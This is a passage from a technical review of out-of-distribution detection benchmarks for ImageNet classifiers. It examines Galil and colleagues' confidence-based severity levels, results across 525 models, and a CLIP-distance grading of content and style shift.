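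The filtered tests were especially hard for models built on the same pretrained network as the filter. This is compatible with the result from Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained their ResNet-50 from scratch, so it shared no pretrained weights with the filter. The models' ranking also changed with the choice of filter. Phang and colleagues point out that some of this may be noise, because models that all score close to chance can swap places when only a few answers change.

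Galil and colleagues also object that ImageNet-O has only one level of difficulty. A medical system may need to detect even the hardest novel classes, while classes of median difficulty may matter more for an entertainment app. A test set of only hard images can't show how well a detector handles classes of median difficulty.

### The pool of novel classes

Galil and colleagues gave up on finding one set of classes that is equally hard for every model. Their method, which they first outlined in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (2022), builds a separate test for each combination of model and confidence score. All the tests draw on the same pool of novel classes, which is what remains of ImageNet-21K after the following removals:

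| Removed from the pool | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training classes | Brown bear | They are not novel |
| Hypernyms and hyponyms of training classes | Bear | The pictures may show a training class |
| Parts of a training class, or wholes that contain one | Pool balls and pool tables | Most pictures show both |
| Duplicates of training classes | A second "hen" class | WordNet lists the same thing under two numbers |
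| Classes with fewer than 200 images | | There are too few images to estimate difficulty and then test |

Galil and colleagues draw 200 images at random from each remaining class. They use 150 to estimate how hard the class is and keep the other 50 for the test, matching the number of images per training class in the validation set.

These filters remove whole classes, so they can't catch individual mislabelled pictures. If a photograph of a brown bear is filed under another class, the model will probably give it high confidence, which makes that class seem harder. Label errors therefore tend to collect at the hard end of the ranking.

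Two more filters are optional because their usefulness depends on the task. One removes species that look almost identical to a training class, such as the viceroy, which resembles the monarch. Galil and colleagues keep these species by default, since an expert can tell them apart, but a user who doesn't mind if a classifier calls a viceroy a monarch can exclude them.

The other optional filter removes man-made objects that look alike but have different uses. A cue ball and a ping-pong ball are both plain white balls, and Galil and colleagues think someone who knew neither game could easily confuse them. These objects are harder to defend as a fair test than the butterflies, because a clear photograph of a viceroy shows the black line that identifies it, while a close-up of a white ball on a plain background may not contain enough information for anyone to name the game. If such classes stay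 in the pool, even an ideal detector might not reach an AUROC of 1 at the hard end of the benchmark.

### From severity scores to eleven levels

The severity score of a novel class is the average confidence that the model gives to its estimation images. For a model *f*, a confidence score *κ* and a class *c* with a set *E*<sub>c</sub> of estimation images, it is

*s*(*c* | *f*, *κ*) = (1 / |*E*<sub>c</sub>|) × Σ *κ*(*x* | *f*), summed over the images *x* in *E*<sub>c</sub>

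Here |*E*<sub>c</sub>| is the number of estimation images, which is 150. A high score suggests that the class is hard to detect.

The method then sorts all the classes by severity score and forms groups of 1,000, the number of classes in ImageNet-1K. A pool of 20,000 classes would allow about 10<sup>1722</sup> groups of that size, far too many to consider, so the method uses only runs of 1,000 consecutive classes in the sorted list. Sliding a window along the list one class at a time gives *N* − 999 groups for a pool of *N* classes.

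The benchmark keeps eleven of these groups, one at every tenth percentile from 0 to 100, as severity levels 0 to 10. Level 0 contains the 1,000 classes with the lowest severity scores, level 5 the middle 1,000 and level 10 the highest 1,000. The AUROC at each level compares that level's 50,000 test images with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet-1K validation set.

This miniature version uses invented numbers. It has six novel classes, two estimation images per class and a window of two classes. The table lists the classes after sorting.

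| Class | Confidence on the two estimation images | Severity score |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.25 |
| P | 0.30, 0.50 | 0.40 |
| T | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50 |
| S | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.60 |
| U | 0.95, 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.90, 0.80 | 0.85 |

The window produces five groups: R and P, P and T, T and S, S and U, and U and Q. If the benchmark has three levels, at percentiles 0, 50 and 100, the easiest is R and P, the middle is T and S, and the hardest is U and Q. The benchmark computes an AUROC for each level from other images of the same classes.

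A different model might give Q the lowest score of the six, which would put Q in that model's easiest level. With real classes, Galil and colleagues found that most novel ones appeared at every one of the eleven levels for at least one model.

Sorting and testing use separate images so that the same chance error doesn't affect both. If a class's estimation images happen to get unusually high confidence, the class moves up the list, and testing on those images would make it look harder than it is. With 150 images, the chance error is usually small. If confidence within a class has a standard deviation of 0.3, the typical error of the average is 0.3/√150, or about 0.02.

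Neighbouring levels can share classes. Neighbouring windows start (*N* − 1,000)/10 classes apart, so the levels are separate only if the pool has at least 11,000 classes. With a pool of 8,000, each level would share 300 classes with the next. Even without overlap, neighbouring levels have similar severity scores by design, so Galil and colleagues were not surprised that these levels ranked the models in similar orders.

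The method also takes much more computing than a fixed test set. For a pool of 10,000 classes, each new detector has to score 1.5 million estimation images before the test can begin, about 30 times the number of images in SSB-hard. Galil and colleagues published ready-made benchmarks for their 525 models, but only for MSP. They repeated the whole procedure for each of the other confidence scores they tested. Reusing the classes that were hard for MSP might have given those scores an unfair advantage, just as ImageNet-O may favour networks other than the ResNet-50 used to build it.

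### Comparing models on different classes

Zhang and colleagues objected that if every model has its own test, two models at the same severity level face different classes. Galil and colleagues compare their approach to judging a fish and a monkey each by what it finds hardest. They also argue that the results at level 10 allow a direct comparison on the same classes.

Suppose model M has an AUROC of 0.60 on its own level 10, and model N has 0.55 on its own. M's level 10 is supposed to contain the 1,000 classes that are hardest for M, so M should score at least 0.60 on any other 1,000 classes, including those in N's level 10. M should therefore do better than N on N's hardest classes.

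The reverse argument applies to level 0. Suppose M scores 0.98 on its easiest classes and N scores 0.96 on its own. N can't score above 0.96 on any 1,000 classes, so M is better than N on M's easiest classes.

Even if both arguments are sound, they show less than they might seem to. The level 10 argument can establish only that M scores higher on its own hardest group of 1,000 classes than N does on N's hardest group. It doesn't show that M is better than N on M's hardest group, where M scores 0.60 but N might score 0.70, because those classes may be fairly easy for N.

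The arguments also don't extend to levels 1 to 9. They work for levels 10 and 0 because a model's AUROC is supposed to be lowest on level 10 and highest on level 0. But N's level 5 classes could be anywhere in M's ranking, so M's AUROC on its own level 5 doesn't limit its AUROC on N's.

### Mean confidence and AUROC can disagree

A more basic problem is that the level 10 argument depends on level 10 containing the 1,000 classes with the lowest AUROC. The method sorts classes by mean confidence, which can produce a different order.

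A constructed example (the numbers don't come from Galil and colleagues) is enough to show this. Suppose model M gives a confidence of 0.99 to 90% of the training-class images and 0.5 to the other 10%. It is then tested on two novel classes:

| Novel class | Confidence | Mean confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 for every image | 0.80 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.995 for 60% of images, 0.2 for 40% | 0.677 | 0.4 |

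In 90% of cases, a training-class image has a confidence of 0.99 and outscores an image of class A. A training-class image never outscores a class B image at 0.995 and always outscores one at 0.2, so the AUROC for class B is 0.4. Sorting by mean confidence would rank B as the easier class, even though M detects A quite well and does worse than chance on B.

This invalidates the comparison between models. With a window of one class, M's hardest level might be class A, where M's AUROC is 0.9, and model N's might be class B, where N's AUROC is 0.8. The argument implies that M must score at least 0.9 on class B and therefore beat N, but M could score 0.4 there. The same failure is possible with a window of 1,000 if there are enough classes of each kind.

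The two orders differ because AUROC depends only on how a novel image ranks among the training-class images. Raising an image's confidence from 0.2 to 0.4 increases the class's mean more than raising it from 0.98 to 0.995. But in this example, the first change moves the image past none of the training-class images, while the second moves it past 90% of them. MSP may be especially prone to this problem because classifiers often give familiar images a top probability very close to 1, so small differences near 1 can affect AUROC much more than large differences lower down.

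A small change to the severity score would fix this. The method could average the share of training-class images with lower confidence, instead of the confidence itself. Ignoring ties, this average equals one minus the AUROC for the class. Class A would score 0.1 and class B 0.6, so B would correctly rank as harder.

Each class contributes 50 test images, so the AUROC for a level is the plain average of the AUROCs for its classes. If classes were ranked by AUROC, the 1,000 lowest would therefore form the hardest possible group of that size, and the argument would hold, apart from the error in estimating each class's score from 150 images. Galil and colleagues explicitly set that error aside, but they don't mention the mismatch between mean confidence and AUROC.

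The mismatch may be small in practice. Galil and colleagues report that AUROC fell as severity increased for all 525 models, so mean confidence seems to order groups roughly correctly when averaged over 1,000 classes. If M has a large lead at level 10, it probably has a real advantage on the other model's hardest classes. A narrow lead is much weaker evidence, because M's AUROC on those classes could be slightly below its own level 10 result.

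### Why the difficulty curve falls

Plotting AUROC against severity level gives a difficulty curve for each detector. The curve falls from level 0 to level 10 largely because the method sorts classes into levels by their confidence scores, then measures how well the same score detects other images of those classes. A class that scores high on 150 images will usually score high on 50 more.

Even a useless detector's AUROC would fall steadily as severity increases. Suppose a detector uses the brightness of a picture as its confidence score, although brightness doesn't indicate whether a class is new. Classes that people usually photograph against snow or white paper would get high severity scores, and classes they photograph at night would get low ones. The detector would separate the dark classes from most training images and fail on the bright ones.

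The fall is therefore not evidence that closeness in meaning makes a class hard to detect, and neither is the gap between OpenOOD's near and far groups for ImageNet. The method assigns a class to a level only by the model's average confidence on it. Galil and colleagues illustrate the levels with pictures of novel classes that resemble a monarch butterfly to different degrees, but the method doesn't use this resemblance.

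The height of the curve is informative because sorting the classes doesn't guarantee a high AUROC at level 5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.85 at that level separates the middle 1,000 classes from the training classes fairly well. The brightness detector would have an AUROC of around 0.5 there if novel pictures were about as bright as familiar ones on average.

The shape of the curve shows how a detector's failures are distributed. Suppose one detector falls in equal steps from 0.95 at level 0 to 0.65 at level 10, while another stays close to 0.83 up to level 9 and then drops to 0.50. Both average 0.80 over the eleven levels, but the first gets gradually worse across the whole pool, while the second has a limited group of classes that it can't detect at all.

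Height and shape also depend on the pool of classes. Adding several thousand very easy classes, such as handwritten symbols, would move the existing classes to higher severity levels even if the model stayed the same. Level 5 is the middle of one pool, so it isn't comparable with the middle level of a benchmark built from other classes.

Where two detectors' curves cross, the better choice depends on how hard the novel classes are likely to be. CLIP, for example, outperformed most ordinary classifiers at low severity levels but lost that advantage at the highest ones. But each curve describes a detector's performance on its own ranking of the classes, so comparing how well two detectors flag a particular class, such as viceroys, requires testing both on the same pictures of that class.

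## What 525 ImageNet classifiers scored on eleven difficulty levels

In 2023, Galil and colleagues published results for 525 classifiers from two public collections, torchvision and timm. The sample ranges from small networks designed for phones to large vision transformers, but includes nothing released since then. At level 10, with MSP as the confidence score, the typical model did little better than chance.

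### The best model's difficulty curve

ViT-L/32-384 had the highest AUROC at every level. It is a large vision transformer that divides a 384 × 384 pixel image into patches 32 pixels wide. It also came first with each of the five confidence scores in the study: MSP, the maximum logit, negative entropy, ODIN and Monte Carlo (MC) dropout. MC dropout runs an image through the network 30 times with different units randomly switched off, averages the resulting probabilities and computes their entropy.

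Galil and colleagues plot this model's curves without printing the values, but a leaderboard page, HyperAI's *Classification On Imagenet C Ood Class Out Of*, lists three points from each curve:

| Confidence score | Level 0 | Level 5 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.775 |
| ODIN | 0.996 | 0.959 | 0.764 |
| Negative entropy | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.733 |
| MC dropout | 0.995 | 0.948 | 0.712 |
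| MSP | 0.992 | 0.929 | 0.700 |

The leaderboard is a secondary source, but its figures reproduce the gains of 0.4% at level 0 and 9% at level 10 that Galil and colleagues report for ODIN over MSP. These gains are relative, so 9% means a rise from 0.700 to 0.764.

With the maximum logit, AUROC drops by 0.033 from level 0 to level 5, then by 0.188 from level 5 to level 10. Most of this model's failures are therefore in the harder half of the pool.

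Switching from MSP to ODIN removes more errors on the hard classes but a larger proportion of errors on the easy ones. At level 0, MSP ranks a novel image above a training-class image in only about 0.85% of pairs, and ODIN cuts that nearly in half, to 0.45%. At level 10, ODIN reduces the share of misordered pairs from 30% to about 24%, or by a fifth.

Level 10 for each score consists of the classes hardest for that score, so comparing scores at that level probably understates the maximum logit's lead. The maximum logit gets 0.775 on its own hardest classes and would probably do better on the classes hardest for MSP, where MSP gets 0.700.

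Several other vision transformers also beat every other kind of network, including at small sizes. Vision transformers trained with different recipes did not, even with a similar amount of data. Galil and colleagues could not identify what the successful recipes had in common.

### Scores that help one model and harm another

The ranking of the scores in the table doesn't hold for the other models. The maximum logit, which worked best for ViT-L/32-384, lowered AUROC for most of the 525. It had clearly helped the ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on textures, but a result from one network and one kind of novel image is evidently a poor guide to other networks.

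ODIN improved most models but harmed others, and for some its effect worsened as the levels got harder. Part of the harm may come from the settings, because Galil and colleagues used a temperature of 2 and a very small pixel shift for every model. They had tuned these values on seven networks to get the best average over all levels. They suggest that tuning ODIN for a particular model and level could give better results, but this would require example images of novel classes at that level, which someone deploying a classifier may not have.

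Entropy raised the median model's AUROC at every level except 7, 8 and 9. MC dropout helped most at the low levels and was usually slightly better than entropy alone. With ViT-L/32-384, however, MC dropout scored 0.021 below entropy at level 10.

### Pretraining, distillation and the difficulty level

A model's training also affects which levels it does well on. Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models with the same architecture and the same training except for one method, and two methods improved detection:

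- **Pretraining on ImageNet-21K** teaches the network to classify the larger collection before it trains on ImageNet-1K.
- **Knowledge distillation** trains the network to reproduce the output of another network, the teacher. For a picture of a monarch, the teacher might give 90% to "monarch" and 6% to another butterfly, which is more information than the label alone contains.

Pretraining gave a larger average gain than distillation up to level 3, but distillation gave more at most levels above that. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, made little difference. A test set of only hard images, such as ImageNet-O, could have shown the benefit of distillation but not that pretraining helps more with easy classes.

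The crossover at level 3 may not be very robust. In their 2022 preprint on 484 models, Galil and colleagues found that distillation helped more than pretraining at every level. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K improved detection up to about level 6 and worsened it above that. Pretraining on billions of roughly labeled Instagram images also lowered AUROC at the high levels. The published version, which used a different sample of models and different filters for the novel classes, doesn't repeat the finding that pretraining does harm. In both versions, pretraining does best relative to distillation on the easy classes.

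Between levels 1 and 9, a gain could also partly reflect the different classes in each network's levels.

### Novel classes that a model has already seen

The novel classes also come from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on the whole collection has already learned from labelled pictures of viceroys, possibly including the test pictures themselves. For such a network, the benchmark measures how well it separates its current classes from classes it learned in pretraining. That may be a realistic task, since many deployed classifiers start from a pretrained network, but it doesn't show how the network responds to something entirely new.

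Vaze and colleagues raised this objection about a single vision transformer. It applies more widely here, because vision transformers lead the ranking and most of those in the 2022 preprint were pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

Galil and colleagues expected earlier exposure to the novel classes to make detection harder and were surprised that pretraining helped at the lower levels. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, tested the effect of exposure more directly. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a new final layer on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They then used pictures from 30 ImageNet classes as novel images. The networks had trained on these classes during pretraining, but not on these exact pictures.

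Some of the networks had learned from ImageNet's labels. Others had used self-supervised methods, which learn from the pictures alone. The table shows the AUROC of MSP for three small vision transformers with CIFAR-100 as the training set:

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | Scenes (iSUN) | 30 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 0.757 | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.895 |
| iBOT, no labels | 0.744 | 0.797 | 0.788 | 0.555 |
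| DINO, no labels | 0.733 | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.566 |

The network pretrained with labels did best on the ImageNet classes, which it had already seen. The two self-supervised networks were close to chance on those classes but beat it on both sets of scenes. According to Miyai and colleagues, pretraining with labels pulls the features of each class into a tight cluster, so an ImageNet class tends to fall outside the regions that the new final layer assigns to the CIFAR classes. Without labels, the features of each class are more scattered, and some fall inside those regions.

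This suggests that exposure makes detection easier for models pretrained on labelled ImageNet-21K, in which case the graded benchmark overstates how well they would detect truly new classes. The comparison is limited because Miyai and colleagues froze the pretrained features, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes them and might break up the old clusters. The ImageNet pictures are also much sharper than enlarged CIFAR pictures, which could make them easier to detect, but all three networks faced this difference, so it can't easily explain why only one did well.

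Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helps on other test sets too. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) found that it produced the strongest detectors on NINCO. The best of these used the Mahalanobis distance and had an FPR95 below 30%. But the improvement could still come from seeing the test classes during pretraining, because ImageNet-21K is so broad that it probably includes many of NINCO's classes. To test this, researchers could leave half of the extra ImageNet-21K classes out of pretraining, then compare AUROC on the included and excluded halves. Galil and colleagues could not do this because they used ready-made models.

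### CLIP at the easy and hard levels

CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures without training on ImageNet. It turns the 1,000 class names into text embeddings and gives each picture the name whose embedding is most similar to the picture's own. Galil and colleagues used that similarity, without a softmax, as the confidence score. The best CLIP model, ResNet-50x64, had a higher mean AUROC over the eleven levels than 96% of the other models. But its lead shrank as the levels got harder, and at level 10 it scored below the median.

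The same happened in a comparison of three ResNet-50 networks that differed in training. One was trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet-1K, one was trained with semi-supervision on extra unlabelled images, and one came from CLIP. The CLIP network scored highest up to level 6, by a wide margin at the lowest levels, and then fell behind the other two.

Galil and colleagues suspect the class names are responsible. "Monarch butterfly" and "viceroy butterfly" share a word, so their text embeddings are similar. A picture of almost any butterfly might therefore match "monarch butterfly" quite well, even if the butterfly's wings look nothing like a monarch's. An ordinary classifier doesn't use the names, so it should confuse two butterflies only when they look alike.

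This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. A simple check would be to change "monarch butterfly" to "monarch" or the Latin name and measure CLIP again. Another possibility is that CLIP isn't trained enough on fine distinctions, since an ordinary classifier learns the boundaries between the 1,000 classes from 1.2 million labelled pictures, while CLIP is given only their names. Both explanations predict a decline at the hard levels.

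CLIP's high average also depends on the choice of score. Adding a softmax made CLIP better at separating its correct answers from its mistakes on familiar pictures, but mediocre at detecting novel classes. The pretraining objection applies to CLIP too, since its web images may have included many of the novel classes. Miyai and colleagues found that CLIP, like the self-supervised networks, is weak at detecting images similar to its pretraining data.

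Newer models show a similar weakness on another set of very hard images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses 655 pictures from ImageNet's validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes. It tests eight CLIP-style models without ImageNet training and eight classifiers trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K, and picks the best confidence score for each model. The best CLIP-style model had an FPR95 of 87.0% with scores based only on the training-class names. The ImageNet classifiers ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%.

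The weakest of those classifiers was a ResNet-50 with no extra pretraining. The strongest was DINOv3, a very large self-supervised network with a new final layer, combined with a variant of the Mahalanobis distance. So self-supervised features can work fairly well with a distance-based score, the remedy Miyai and colleagues also propose. But even DINOv3 accepted nearly two thirds of the novel pictures, so newer networks have not solved detection at the hard levels.

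### Do the levels agree on which model is best?

Galil and colleagues ranked the models by AUROC at each level and compared the rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. With five models, for example, the correlation is 0.4 if the fourth-placed model moves up to first and the top three each drop one place.

The table shows how the rankings at levels 0, 5 and 10 correlate with those at other levels:

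| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.882 | 0.846 | 0.787 | 0.690 | 0.376 |
| Level 5 | 0.846 | 0.918 | 0.980 | 1 | 0.963 | 0.888 | 0.576 |
| Level 10 | 0.376 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.576 | 0.675 | 0.812 | 1 |

Galil and colleagues conclude that the rankings are generally similar across levels and that checking a model on a few levels is usually enough. This is a fair description of levels 0 to 9, because level 5 correlates with each of the other nine at about 0.85 or more. A single test of medium difficulty therefore gives much the same ranking as they do.

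Neighbouring levels correlate at 0.96 to 0.99 up to level 9, but levels 9 and 10 correlate at only 0.812. A ranking of classifiers on the easiest classes is a poor guide to their ranking on the hardest (correlation 0.376), and a ranking at level 5 is only a moderate guide (0.576). Anyone concerned about look-alikes therefore needs to test at level 10.

These correlations cover all 525 models, and the order near the top could be more stable. ViT-L/32-384, at least, comes first at every level.

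Sampling error is probably only part of the reason the correlation is as low as 0.376. If two groups of 50,000 images have the same distribution of scores, the standard error of AUROC is √(100,001 / (12 × 50,000 × 50,000)), or about 0.002. The true error is somewhat larger because images of the same class tend to get similar scores. An error of this size could change the order of models whose AUROCs are very close, and there may be many such models at level 10, where most have AUROCs near 0.5.

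The ability that matters for detecting novel classes may also change at the hardest level. From level 0 to level 8, a model's ImageNet accuracy correlates with its AUROC at 0.60 to 0.73, but the correlation weakens at levels 9 and 10. At level 10, the best predictor of AUROC is how well the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its mistakes on images of known classes. That makes sense for look-alikes, since mistaking a viceroy for a monarch is much like confusing two butterflies that are both known classes.

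Label errors tend to accumulate at level 10. They could also weaken the link with accuracy, because an accurate classifier scores lower on the benchmark when it recognises a familiar object in a mislabelled picture.

At every difficulty level, accuracy predicts detection less well among strong models. For the most accurate fifth of the sample, its correlation with AUROC was only 0.34 to 0.43. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) later tested 56 ResNet-50 models in *One Model, Many Behaviors* and found that detection first rose with accuracy and then declined.

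### Which classes are hard for which models

Most novel classes appeared at each level from 0 to 10 for at least one model. Galil and colleagues take this as a sign that difficulty is usually subjective and varies greatly between models. A few classes, such as the viceroy, were exceptions and reached level 10 for most or even all models. Galil and colleagues add in the 2022 preprint that level 10 was the only level with any classes common to all models.

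"At least one model" is a weak condition when there are 525 models. If a class had a 1% chance of landing at level 0 for any given model, independently of the others, the chance of it landing there for at least one model would be 1 − 0.99⁵²⁵, or about 99.5%. So the finding would hold even if nearly all models agreed on where most classes belong and a few unusual networks disagreed. The correlation between two models' rankings of the novel classes would be a better measure, but Galil and colleagues report correlations only between rankings of the models.

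A class can also change level without becoming much easier or harder to detect, because the levels are percentiles. For ViT-L/32-384, AUROC with the maximum logit differs by only 0.033 between levels 0 and 5, so disagreement about the order of the easier classes may have little practical effect. The order matters much more between levels 5 and 10 for this model.

If models disagree substantially, no fixed distance can predict difficulty well for all of them, because a fixed distance, such as path length in WordNet, ranks the novel classes in the same order for every model. Suppose the 525 models' rankings of the novel classes had an average correlation of *r* with each other. The average correlation between those rankings and any fixed ranking could then be no higher than about √*r*, which is about 0.71 if *r* is 0.5. A real distance would probably do worse, because it would also misjudge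 some of the difficulty that the models have in common.

A fixed distance can still help identify the classes that are hard for nearly all models. The viceroy is close to the monarch in both meaning and appearance, so a measure based on the nearest training class should rate it as hard. But such a measure can't show that a particular network is unusually bad at detecting some other class.

*Unified Out Of Distribution Detection*, another 2023 framework, makes a different part of the task depend on the model. It defines the images a detector should accept as those the classifier labels correctly. The detector should therefore accept a cartoon of a brown bear if the network recognises it and reject it if the network gets it wrong.

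Later benchmarks such as ImageNet-X (2025) and Fi-ImageNet-1k (2026) test every model on the same set of novel images. Such a set shows how performance changes with difficulty only if the images are graded by something other than the tested model's confidence.

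## Ranking images by their distance in CLIP's embedding space

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) grade difficulty with a separate model, CLIP, so every detector can be tested on the same images. WordNet distances and severity levels grade whole classes, but this method grades each image, once for its content and once for its style.

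### Degrees of novelty

The paper's subtitle, *A Sorites Paradox*, refers to the puzzle that taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, yet no particular grain marks the point where it stops being one. Long and colleagues argue that novelty is similar, because there is no sharp threshold for how different a picture must be from the training pictures to count as novel.

Class labels often make an image count as novel even when it shows a training class or something very similar. "African bush elephant" counts as novel if the training class is "African elephant". A picture labelled "food" may show corn, and one labelled "athlete" may show someone in a T-shirt, though corn and T-shirts are both training classes. Other benchmarks remove such pictures by hand, which is laborious and subjective. The Incremental Shift benchmark (IS-OOD) keeps them and measures how far each one is from the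 training set.

Even with grading, the benchmark treats every picture in a group as novel when it computes an AUROC, so a detector lowers its score by accepting a picture of corn. But grading confines most of these doubtful cases to the closest groups.

### Splitting an embedding into content and style

CLIP represents a picture or a caption as a list of *l* numbers, *f*. The method multiplies this list by an *l* × *l* matrix *W* and cuts the result in two:

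*f*<sub>sem</sub> = the first *l*/2 numbers of *fW*

*f*<sub>cov</sub> = the last *l*/2 numbers of *fW*

The first half should represent content and the second half style. Long and colleagues train *W* on captions, because changing one part of a sentence is easy and few image datasets have style labels. Each training step uses three captions, such as "a photo of a teapot" (*t*), "a photo of a bear" (*t*<sub>ss</sub>, a semantic shift) and "a sketch of a teapot" (*t*<sub>cs</sub>, a covariate shift). The contents come from the class names in ImageNet-21K and the styles from CLIP's standard prompts.

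In the semantic half, the two teapots should be closer together than the teapot and the bear. In the covariate half, the two photos should be closer together than the photo and the sketch. A triplet loss for each half penalises the opposite order:

*L*<sub>sem</sub> = dist<sub>sem</sub>(*t*, *t*<sub>cs</sub>) − dist<sub>sem</sub>(*t*, *t*<sub>ss</sub>) + *α*

*L*<sub>cov</sub> = dist<sub>cov</sub>(*t*, *t*<sub>ss</sub>) − dist<sub>cov</sub>(*t*, *t*<sub>cs</sub>) + *α*

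Here dist is the cosine distance and *α* is a fixed margin. The paper's formula for *L*<sub>cov</sub> subtracts a distance from itself, which must be a misprint. A third term, ‖*W*ᵀ*W* − *I*‖², keeps *W* close to orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects the space, so the two halves together still contain all the information in the original embedding.

CLIP's training puts pictures close to their captions, so Long and colleagues apply the same *W* to pictures. Each ImageNet-21K picture *x* then gets two distances:

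*D*<sub>sem</sub>(*x*) = the smallest dist(*x*<sub>sem</sub>, *y*<sub>sem</sub>) over all ImageNet-1K pictures *y*

*D*<sub>cov</sub>(*x*) = the smallest dist(*x*<sub>cov</sub>, *y*<sub>cov</sub>) over all ImageNet-1K pictures *y*

In practice, they use the tenth-nearest image instead of the nearest, so that a single odd training image can't determine the grade. They divide each of the two distances into eight levels, which gives 64 groups of images, and compare each group with the ImageNet-1K test images.

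They call CLIP a "referee" and assume that its training data covered everything in the benchmark. They also object that Galil and colleagues' severity levels depend on models that have learned only the training classes and may therefore misjudge anything else. It may matter more that CLIP isn't the model under test. With severity levels, AUROC falls as difficulty rises even for a useless detector, whereas ranking by CLIP distance doesn't guarantee that a ResNet-50 will do worst on the images closest in CLIP's embedding space.

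### Content matters much more than style for most detectors

Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, including four that this report has not yet described. ASH removes most of the network's last-layer activations before computing the logits, and DICE keeps only the last-layer weights that contribute most. RankFeat subtracts the strongest component of the features. GradNorm uses the size of the gradients that would result from pushing the network's probabilities towards a uniform distribution.

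For most of the eight, AUROC rose by nearly 0.40 from the smallest semantic shift to the largest, compared with a gap of only 0.05 to 0.06 between the Easy and Hard splits of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The difference is partly because the new scale has a wider range and grades pictures one by one. The lowest level also contains mislabelled pictures of training classes, and the published procedure has no step that removes ImageNet-1K's own classes from ImageNet-21K. No detector should flag these pictures as novel, so they lower AUROC at that level.

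Two numbers summarise each curve. With *x*<sub>i</sub> as the AUROC at level *i*, *x̄* as the mean AUROC and 4.5 as the mean of the eight levels, they are:

correlation = Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)(*i* − 4.5) / √(Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)² × Σ(*i* − 4.5)²)

slope = |Σ(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x̄*)(*i* − 4.5)| / Σ(*i* − 4.5)²

The second number, which Long and colleagues call "sensitivity", is the steepness of the best-fitting straight line, in points per level. The table also lists each detector's mean AUROC on all of ImageNet-21K.

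| Detector | Correlation with semantic level | Slope, points per level | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 0.98 | 6.64 | 0.654 |
| MSP | 0.97 | 5.59 | 0.680 |
| ASH | 0.98 | 5.56 | 0.723 |
| ODIN | 0.97 | 5.26 | 0.741 |
| DICE | 0.97 | 4.52 | 0.694 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.98 | 3.50 | 0.523 |
| GradNorm | 0.91 | 1.27 | 0.701 |
| RankFeat | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.573 |

Over the seven steps from level 1 to level 8, the fitted line rises by 39 points for MSP and 46 for KNN, but only about 25 for the Mahalanobis distance, 9 for GradNorm and less than 6 for RankFeat.

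GradNorm's correlation of 0.91 looks close to KNN's 0.98, although KNN's curve is five times as steep, because correlation measures only how closely the points follow a straight line. Suppose one detector has AUROCs of 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 on four levels, and another has 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703. Both correlations are 1, but the slopes are 10 points per level and 0.1. The size of the change cancels out because the formula for correlation divides by the spread of the AUROCs. RankFeat and MSP show the same effect when FPR95 replaces AUROC. Their correlations are −0.97 and −0.98, but FPR95 falls by only 1.5 points per level for RankFeat, against 6.0 for MSP.

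Long and colleagues treat a steep semantic slope as a sign of a good detector, and KNN has the steepest. But the slope doesn't measure the height of the curve, and KNN has a lower mean AUROC than GradNorm. If each mean is roughly the midpoint of the fitted line, KNN rises from about 0.42 at level 1 to 0.89 at level 8, while GradNorm rises from 0.66 to 0.75. KNN would then be much better than GradNorm on distant images and much worse on close ones.

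KNN may also have an advantage on this scale because the benchmark's grade is itself a nearest-neighbour distance, measured in CLIP's features instead of the ResNet-50's. Some of KNN's steep slope could come from that similarity.

Style had less influence. AUROC fell with covariate level for seven of the eight detectors, by at most 2.2 points per level. Long and colleagues suggest that an unusual style makes it harder for the network to extract a picture's content. Noda and colleagues assume the opposite, that detectors respond more to covariate shift than to semantic shift, which is why they took all of ImageNet-X from one collection. Both could be right, since ImageNet-21K contains few pictures in drastically different styles.

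ImageNet-21K contains few simple or strange inputs. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) reports that leading feature-based detectors catch subtle changes in content well but miss very simple images and sensor noise. AUROC may therefore not keep rising with distance beyond ImageNet-21K.

### Generated pictures in stronger styles

To cover more styles, Long and colleagues built a second test set, Syn-IS, with SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator. Their prompts combined ImageNet-21K class names with 51 style templates, including watercolour, pixel art, stained glass and several kinds of papercut. They graded each prompt by the distance between its CLIP text embedding and the embeddings of the ImageNet-1K pictures, then generated 5,000 pictures for each of the 64 groups.

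The levels come from the prompts, so a picture can have the wrong grade if the generator didn't follow its prompt. The distances also run from text to pictures, so level 3 here doesn't mean the same as level 3 for the photographs. The direction of each trend is easier to compare than its size. In this table a minus sign means that AUROC fell as the level rose:

| Detector | Covariate slope, photographs | Covariate slope, generated | Semantic slope, generated |
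|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | −1.98 | +2.91 | +2.71 |
| KNN | −2.18 | +1.71 | +3.30 |
| ASH | −1.73 | +0.75 | +3.52 |
| ODIN | −0.46 | +0.72 | +2.71 |
| MSP | −1.95 | +0.23 | +2.33 |
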